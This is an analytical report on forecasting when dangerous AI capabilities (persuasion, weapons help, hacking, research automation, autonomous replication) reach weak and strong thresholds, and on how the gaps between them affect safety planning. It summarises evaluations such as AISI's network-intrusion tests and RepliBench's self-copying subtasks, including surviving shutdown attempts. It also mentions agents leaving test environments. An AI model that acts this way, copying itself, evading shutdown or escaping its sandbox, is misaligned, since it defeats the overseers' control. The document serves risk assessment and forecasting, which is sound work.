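| Persuasion | Matches ordinary people in live debate | March 2024 | Runs a campaign that changes what large numbers of people do | Not shown |
| Autonomous replication | Starts a separate copy of itself when told to, with nothing in the way | December 2024 | Pays for its copies and keeps them going while people try to shut them down | Not shown |
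| Help with weapons | Its developer can't rule out significant help to beginners | May 2025 | Stands in for a leading specialist | Not shown |
| Research automation | Writes most of a leading developer's code | Probably late 2025 | Replaces the research staff | Not reached |
| Hacking | Takes over a small, weakly defended test network | April 2026 | Takes over a hardened test network | December 2026 |

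Hacking was the last of the five capabilities to reach its weak threshold, but it is the only one known to have reached its strong threshold.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has the best experimental evidence. Four large randomised trials published in 2025 tested it in live debates (Francesco Salvi and colleagues), in an online quiz (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues), on British political issues (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues), and on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (Hause Lin and colleagues).

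| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Human debaters | GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of gaining agreement if it knew personal details about its opponent, and did about as well as people if it did not |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 | People paid extra for persuading | Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, and the answer a person was pushing 59.9% of the time |
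| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | A fixed 200-word message | A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more |
| Lin and colleagues | About 6,000 | Video advertisements in earlier US elections | In the US, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of the advertisements |

The effects were sometimes large. In Canada and Poland, Lin's chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The most persuasive set-up in Hackenburg's trial moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

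None of these trials reaches the strong threshold. The human opponents were ordinary participants, some of whom could earn a bonus, rather than professional campaigners. The people being persuaded had agreed to take part and were paid to stay in the conversation, whereas a voter at home can leave at any time. A model that outperforms these opponents in a ten-minute conversation may still be unable to get millions of people to talk to it.

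### Help with weapons

The date for weapons capability is based on a precaution Anthropic took on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent on 17 July, also without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

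Tests of knowledge gave the companies good reason for caution. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation that tests advanced models, found that these models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

A trial of practical work gave a much less clear result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 beginners through a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core tasks, a handful of people in each. The best estimate was that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from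 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

This trial ran during the same months in which both companies tightened their safeguards. Weapons assistance arrived in May 2025 if the threshold is that it can't be ruled out, but it had not been shown with that summer's models if the threshold is that beginners in a laboratory clearly do better.

The strong threshold in the table is the higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. No developer is known to have announced that a model has reached it.

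### Hacking

AISI's test network The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

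The network was an easy target because it had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a forecaster whose threshold was success in half of all attempts couldn't tell from this test whether Mythos Preview had reached it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed The Last Ones as well, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed every attack simulation AISI had.

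By then AISI had begun building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

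| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above about 78%. The models also did things AISI had not seen in its networks before, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools.

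The test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that these models can get through strong passive defences, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a security team were watching.

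A stricter threshold would still be unmet. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. Because the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the four labels don't form a Guttman scale. But a forecaster who had chosen "solves an elite challenge" as the strong threshold would still record all five capabilities as not yet arrived.

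### Research automation

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (October 2026). Claude's share therefore passed 50% between February 2025 and May 2026.

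Code is only part of research, and a model can write most of the code while people make nearly all the decisions. Anthropic's other main measure, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is a broader estimate of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

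The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic got this number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

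Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness. The figure also doesn't show a 26% reduction in research time, because the tasks that people still lead may be the ones that delay everything else.

AI seems to have improved faster at the engineering parts of research than at the parts that need judgement. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. To test judgement, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and compared their choices with what a model would have done next. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Both figures overstate the model's judgement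 relative to the researchers', because the researchers had chosen badly in every case.

AI became able to write code first, then to run well-defined experiments, and it is still weakest at deciding what to work on. Christiano's argument about weaker versions predicts this kind of order.

The other test in Anthropic's policy is whether automation has doubled the pace of AI progress, a milestone between AI writing most of the code and AI replacing the staff. People disagree about whether this has happened. METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

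| Source | Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Not yet |
| Anthropic's private version of the same report | Probably just short, but possibly yes |
| METR, reviewing that report in November | Plausibly yes, for the models of mid-July |
| Anthropic's share-sale filing, November | It "may imminently" happen |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, November | Apparently yes |

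Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the difference between the private and public versions of the August report. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, but readers of the public version learned only that the number was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, even though they may have crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing and considers the threshold already crossed.

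Outsiders can't settle this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The strong threshold in the table is easier to judge. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two best available, real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that can't yet do one employee's job at a small research organisation probably can't replace the whole research staff of a large developer.

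### Autonomous replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the earliest claim about replication in December 2024. They reported that two openly available models, when told to copy themselves, started a separate working copy in 50% and 90% of trials. The models already had access to their own files and to a computer that could run them. Copying files under those conditions is an ordinary task for a systems administrator, so this is a very weak threshold.

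AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, breaks autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining a model's files, getting them onto a new computer, acquiring money or other resources, and staying in operation. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of the time, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks and on the hardest version of 9. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy files out of poorly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

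In its first trends report, in December 2025, AISI reported that two models had success rates above 60% on its replication tests, but it judged that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Even a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of RepliBench's four parts would pass all four only 41% of the time.

These results are old by the standards of AI. A model that can take over Zero Energy would probably be much better at obtaining files and computers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. But no known public test has shown a model combining the abilities to cover its own costs, run copies on outside computers and keep them running while people try to stop it. In 2026 several developers and testers reported that agents had left their test environments, but that is only one part of replication.

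### How the threshold changes the order

A forecaster who assumed that the capabilities would reach their strong thresholds in the same order as their weak ones would have scored a concordance of zero. Only hacking has a date for its strong threshold, so only the four pairs that include hacking can be scored. The forecaster would have put hacking last in all four, but it came first.

This is less bad than it sounds, because all four errors come from the position of one capability. A random ordering would have a one in five chance of putting the capability that arrived first in last place.

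Hacking's position in the weak order also depends on the test. Before AISI built whole networks, it used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a flaw to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them a year later. If the weak threshold were a first success on such an exercise, hacking would have arrived during that year, possibly before AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. The forecaster might then have had one of the four pairs right instead of none.

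A comparison within one company avoids some of this arbitrariness. OpenAI's framework grades help with weapons and hacking on the same scale, with a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological and chemical weapons in July 2025, and for hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. At the Critical level the order is reversed. OpenAI announced in late summer 2026 that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and it is not known to have announced the same for weapons.

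Even with hindsight, it isn't possible to establish whether the pace of research at Anthropic doubled before the strong form of hacking arrived, because the answer depends on which evidence one accepts. The pace may have doubled by July 2026, by October, or not at all. The strong form of hacking arrived in the late summer if OpenAI's announcement counts, and in December if only AISI's test does.

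### Did anyone predict this order?

Very few people stated an order for all five capabilities in advance. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate all five as a single risk, so the ratings don't show which one the experts expected first.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast part of this order in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Evidence from the following year pointed the same way. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, note that when Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models for several dangerous capabilities in 2024, manipulation and deception were the most advanced. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have expected persuasion to reach a dangerous level first. Since then, AI has settled famous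 mathematical problems and broken into a hardened network, while its advantage over ordinary people in the persuasion trials is a few percentage points. Altman's forecast remains open because AI has not clearly reached either superhuman persuasion or superhuman general intelligence.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, comes closest to giving a full order. In the scenario, a model in late 2025 is a good hacker and could substantially help people designing biological weapons. By early 2026, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027, a model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and by November 2027, AI is superhumanly good at politics.

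This scenario's order can be checked for eight of the ten pairs of capabilities, because it ties hacking with weapons and neither replication nor political persuasion has been shown. It has seven pairs right if we date help with weapons to Anthropic's precaution of May 2025. It may have the eighth pair, hacking and research, wrong, because nobody knows exactly when AI began to speed up research by half. If help with weapons counts only once it has been demonstrated in a laboratory, the scenario has four pairs right and one wrong, and the other three are open or unclear.

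This result is better than that of the survey forecasts, but the scenario used a low threshold for weapons and an extremely high one for persuasion. If the persuasion threshold had been matching an ordinary person in debate, AI would have reached it before any of the other events. Some of the scenario's dates were also wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that research at Anthropic is speeding up several months earlier than the scenario predicted.

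Company safety frameworks imply even less about order. The levels within one capability have arrived in sequence, as OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking did, but that order was easy to predict. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for the same safeguards if a model either greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate. That could suggest the company expected both at about the same stage, but when it applied those safeguards in 2025, it was only because of concerns about weapons.

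### Why the dates are uncertain

A capability can exist for months or years before anyone measures it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Salvi and colleagues first reported its success in debates in March 2024, and their paper appeared in a journal in May 2025. Persuasion would be the first capability to reach its weak threshold if dated by either of the first two events, but if dated by journal publication, it would come after replication and at almost the same time as weapons.

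Unreleased models add another delay. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release. A developer could reach a threshold with a model it never releases or describes, and the public record would then show a later model or a competitor as first.

Testers also tend to build a test only once they suspect that models might pass it. AISI started work on harder networks after Mythos Preview had beaten The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced by September, also solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so the ability existed well before AISI's report in December. If AISI had finished the network in August, the recorded date might be three months earlier. Recorded dates also depend on how many tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, testers allow. AISI allowed Mythos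 Preview 100 million, and its performance was still rising when it reached that limit.

Precautionary announcements push dates in the opposite direction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal. OpenAI then declared the threshold met, and AISI later said its own results supported that view, so the precaution proved justified within months. For weapons, nobody has yet published a test that would confirm or refute the precaution of May 2025, so the table compares a suspicion about weapons with a demonstration of another capability.

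Estimates from inside companies can be too high or too low. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that research automation posed little risk, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

The order also depends on which models someone can use. In 2025, AISI found in tests that openly downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking. The gap later narrowed, although AISI cautions that this may not hold for the abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There may be almost no gap in persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model that was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Persuasion has therefore arrived much further ahead of hacking for a criminal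 who can use only downloadable models than for a leading developer.

The most serious problem is that hacking is much easier to test safely than the other capabilities. AISI can build a fake company, let a model attack it at a cost of $168, and check automatically whether the model got in. No responsible organisation will run equivalent tests of the other capabilities. Testing the strong form of persuasion would mean running an influence campaign on real voters, testing weapons capability would mean seeing whether someone could make a weapon, and testing replication would mean releasing a system that might not be recoverable.

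The scoring method for unfinished lists assumes that an event nobody has recorded has not happened. That is reasonable for a Moon base, which everyone would notice, but less safe for AI persuasion or self-copying, since a strong form of either might exist unnoticed until someone used it. Hacking may have come first partly because it was the only one of the five capabilities whose strong form anyone could look for.

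## Can the gaps between capabilities be forecast?

The simplest way to forecast a gap is to divide a distance by a speed. If thresholds A and B each correspond to a score on some scale of general capability, then

gap = (score needed for B − score needed for A) / points gained per year

Forecasters can estimate the speed of progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best score would take six months to rise from one threshold to another seven points higher, or three months if progress became twice as fast.

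Nobody knows exactly what score a dangerous capability requires. Even for leading models that have been tested, Epoch's 90% ranges extend about three points either side of the score, and a threshold that no model has reached is harder to estimate. Suppose the estimate of each threshold has a standard deviation of 5 points and the two errors are independent. The distance between the thresholds then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, and the chance that A comes first is Φ(7 / 7.1), or 84%.

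| Speed of progress | Expected gap | Middle 90% of the range for the gap | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 14 months | −9 to 37 months | 84% |
| 14 points a year | 6 months | −4 to 16 months | 84% |
| 28 points a year | 3 months | −2 to 8 months | 84% |

A negative gap means that B came first. The last column never changes because scores reach the lower threshold first however fast they rise. The gap depends on that speed as well as on the distance between the thresholds, so forecasting it involves one more possible source of error.

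### How steady is the speed?

The slowest pace in the table is Epoch's figure for models that don't reason at length before answering. In an earlier analysis covering a longer period, Epoch AI found that the pace of the whole frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A forecaster using the pace just before then would have predicted a gap of more than ten months between thresholds seven points apart, but at the new pace the gap was less than six months.

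The speed may have changed again in 2026. Epoch's trend line put the best score at 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released three days earlier, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief" (November 2026). The trend line doesn't reach that score until April 2027. The record rose by 11.5 points between June and November, or about 28 points a year, but a handful of releases is too few to establish a new trend.

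Scores also rise in steps, because developers release models one at a time. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7, about five months of average progress in one day. The formula predicts a gap of two and a half months between thresholds at 138 and 141, but o1 would have crossed both at once. For thresholds this close together, the gap depends mostly on release schedules.

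### How *AI 2027* estimated its gaps

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relies on the same division. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures distance in years of human research and speed as the factor by which AI accelerates that research.

The chain has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times faster, and can be run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median one. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead in every cognitive task. Coding is part of research, and research is a cognitive task, so these definitions fix the order and leave only the gaps uncertain.

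| Gap | Human research needed (median and 80% range) | AI speed-up at the start and end | Median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | March to July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | July to November 2027 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | November 2027 to April 2028 |

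Research that would take humans four years would take almost ten months at five times human speed and about two months at 25 times. A simulation that raised the speed-up gradually gave a median of 0.3 years. The later steps would take humans far longer, but AI also speeds up research far more by then, so the median dates are still only four or five months apart. If the speed-up had stayed at five times, the gaps would have been about ten months, four years and 19 years.

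To estimate the first distance, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing. Otherwise, it might need new training exercises, which human engineers could develop in about two years, or about five if the exercises required much more computing power. It might also need a scientific advance, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected to take about five years. They assumed that such a coder would write and debug code about 100 times faster than people, but that research as a whole would speed up only fivefold because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

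All this assumed that the coder arrived in March 2027 and that computing power for training did not grow. Even so, the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Four outside forecasters from FutureSearch put the first gap at 0.55 years instead of 0.3.

### What the revisions changed

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original calculations in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before that milestone. The old version had assumed that doubling research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder to make. A bug had also exaggerated the early speed-ups. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments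 need, and the rest from slower growth in resources and other changed estimates.

The revision also changed the forecast gaps after the superhuman coder. In the 2025 version, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new median case, improvements in research judgement alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months with a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years with 1.2. Growing computing power would shorten the second figure, but a modest change in one ratio can still turn a gap of months into one of years. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a 38% chance that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as fast as the 2025 median of about a year.

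Later revisions used a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed these changes mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

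In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up now, a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder, and five months for each doubling of the speed-up minus one. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting instead from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives 13 months, and starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, gives 44. The time to the next milestone is therefore uncertain even in its starting point, because nobody has measured today's speed-up well.

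The August revision also allowed for the time needed to train a new model before a discovery can improve it. This made very short gaps less likely.

### How the early milestones compare with events

Most of the outcomes in this table come from the August update and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The last is based on METR's study of Anthropic.

| Prediction | Outcome |
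|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead of American rivals |
| China merges its main AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
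| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months behind |
| AI speeds up AI research 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | About 2 times at Anthropic, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, they put it at 70% to 90%. At 65%, a four-month gap in the scenario would last about six months.

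These percentages depend on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject, but averaging them individually would have raised the February figure to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Individual scores can also change quickly. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project said that company valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on schedule within a few months.

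The research speed-up was well behind schedule in February and may have caught up by autumn. The comparison is loose, however, because METR's figure is for progress on well-defined tasks at one company, while the scenario's is for progress on algorithms. More importantly, every prediction scored so far concerns the period before the superhuman coder, so the forecasts of the three gaps after it remain untested.

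### The case against the forecasts, and the replies

Critics mainly object that small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the December model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

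Kwa's simpler version has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI must become between 4.5 and 67 times more powerful, counting both computing power and better software, to go from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%. At Kwa's starting rates, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software improves fivefold, so the total grows 13-fold a year and the step would take between 7 and 20 months. The estimated gap between two levels of the same capability therefore varies nearly threefold, before counting any uncertainty about the rates.

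Kwa still found the broad conclusion fairly robust. His median estimate for when 99% of AI research would be automated was late 2032, and he thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

The August update answers the same objection by comparing three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for the automated coder. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement also provides little evidence about the later gaps. The AI Futures Project attributes most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement about those gaps to how quickly AI improves at research judgement, which is harder to measure than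 coding.

A second objection is that limited computing power keeps researchers waiting for experiments. If waiting takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI can't shorten it, then even instant coding makes research only 2.5 times faster. For a fivefold speed-up, the part that AI can't shorten must take no more than 20% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a company with almost unlimited coding labour would use its chips better, for example by concentrating them on its most promising projects. The December revision nevertheless accepted much of the objection.

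Benchmarks may also overstate how close a milestone is in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short in its tests of real work. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, and a later METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought the later estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Forecasts based on programmers' speed-up are closer to real work than those based on time horizons, but the highest speed-up estimates come from programmers rating themselves.

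FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention to cause longer delays. A year later, its forecasters found many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. The August forecasts don't cover delays from government intervention, because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow development, longer gaps won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

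### Eight months in hacking

Hacking provides one observed gap between a weak and a strong threshold. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s small test network in April 2026, and AISI reported success on its hardest network, Zero Energy, on 1 December. The gap is eight months by the dates of the reports and shorter by those of the models. It might have been longer without the head start from the setup error, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes.

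OpenAI's models allow a rough check of the distance-over-speed formula. GPT-5.4, with 156.5 points on Epoch's index, failed to complete the small network in AISI's tests, while GPT-5.5, with 158.7, succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol, with 161.1, failed on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, with 169, succeeded. The scores needed to pass the two tests are therefore between 2.4 and 12.5 points apart, or 2 to 11 months at 14 points a year. The observed gap falls within that range, but the range is wide even though it was calculated using the outcomes of both tests.

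The institute seems not to have expected so short a gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks models could complete, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well.

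To see how much this matters, suppose that Zero Energy would take an expert 200 hours (an invented figure), ten times as long as the small network. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. Both estimates put the small network first, but the November estimate implies a gap of 27 months and the February estimate a gap of 16. The observed gap was eight months, which would require a doubling every 2.4 months.

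Hacking ability also improved unevenly. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of easy challenges and 15% of medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 30%. The odds of success rose tenfold on the easy challenges and less than threefold on the medium ones. A forecast that assumed a single rate of improvement for hacking would have been wrong for at least one of these levels.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's forecast about hacking. They thought AI was very good at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it could hack alone, which became clear two months later.

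### Are gaps harder to forecast than order?

The gaps between capabilities are usually harder to forecast than their order, because any change in the speed of progress alters the gaps, but it alters the order only if it affects one capability more than another. In the extreme case, the *AI 2027* chain, the order is certain by definition, but the 80% range for the final date covers more than 70 years.

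The exception is a pair of thresholds that are close together. Suppose they are one point apart, each uncertain by 5 points as before. The predicted order has only a 56% chance of being right, but if progress is 14 points a year, there is a 95% chance that the two capabilities arrive within a year of each other. So a forecast that two capabilities will arrive at about the same time can be good even when a forecast of which will arrive first is little better than chance. If progress slows to seven points a year, though, the chance that they arrive within a year of each other falls to 67%, while the chance that the predicted order is right stays at 56%.

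### Why research automation matters most for later gaps

Gaining any capability can bring forward another that depends on it, as hacking might do for replication. Research automation can also speed up AI progress in general, which shortens the time to every later threshold. Suppose research automation and two other capabilities have thresholds spaced seven points apart, and scores rise by 14 points a year. If research automation comes last, the other two arrive six months apart. If it comes first and speeds up progress fivefold, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected of a superhuman coder, each of the later gaps falls to about five weeks.

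Research automation can change the order of the capabilities that follow it, although in the earlier example with yearly rates, a capability's effect on a later one could not change which of the two came first. Suppose one capability needs six more months of software research and another needs four months of laboratory trials that better software can't shorten. The one that needs laboratory trials would normally arrive first. If automation makes research five times faster, the software research takes about five weeks, and the capability that depends on it arrives first instead. Help with weapons might fall behind hacking in this way if it depends on slow laboratory work.

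The effect will probably be gradual, since AI already does part of the research. Forecasters therefore risk counting AI's help twice. If AI has already doubled a company's pace, for example, a forecaster might take that pace as the human baseline and then double it again for automation. In August, Lifland and colleagues found a version of this error in their own model. They had treated the current rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI, and corrected this because the assumption was "increasingly false".

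## How can people plan when the order is uncertain, or change it?

Suppose a developer has one safety team, which can build one safeguard at a time and needs a year for each. Capability A will arrive in a year, and capability B two years after that. If the team knows the order, it builds A's safeguard first, finishing it as A arrives and finishing B's a year before B does. If it starts with B's, it has no protection against A for a year after A arrives.

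If B follows A after only three months, knowing the order helps much less. The team finishes one safeguard just in time and the other nine months late, whichever capability comes first.

| Gap between the capabilities | Time unprotected if the team knows the order | Time unprotected if it guesses wrong | Benefit of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
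| 2 years | None | 12 months | 12 months |

The benefit equals the gap or the time needed to build a safeguard, whichever is shorter.

When the gap between two capabilities is short, the harm each could do may matter more than their order. Suppose the team is 90% sure that A will come first, with a gap of three months. Starting with A's safeguard leaves B uncovered for 9.3 months on average, while starting with B's leaves A uncovered for 11.7. The team should therefore start with B's safeguard if a month without it is more than about 1.3 times as dangerous as a month without A's. With a two-year gap, the threshold rises to nine times.

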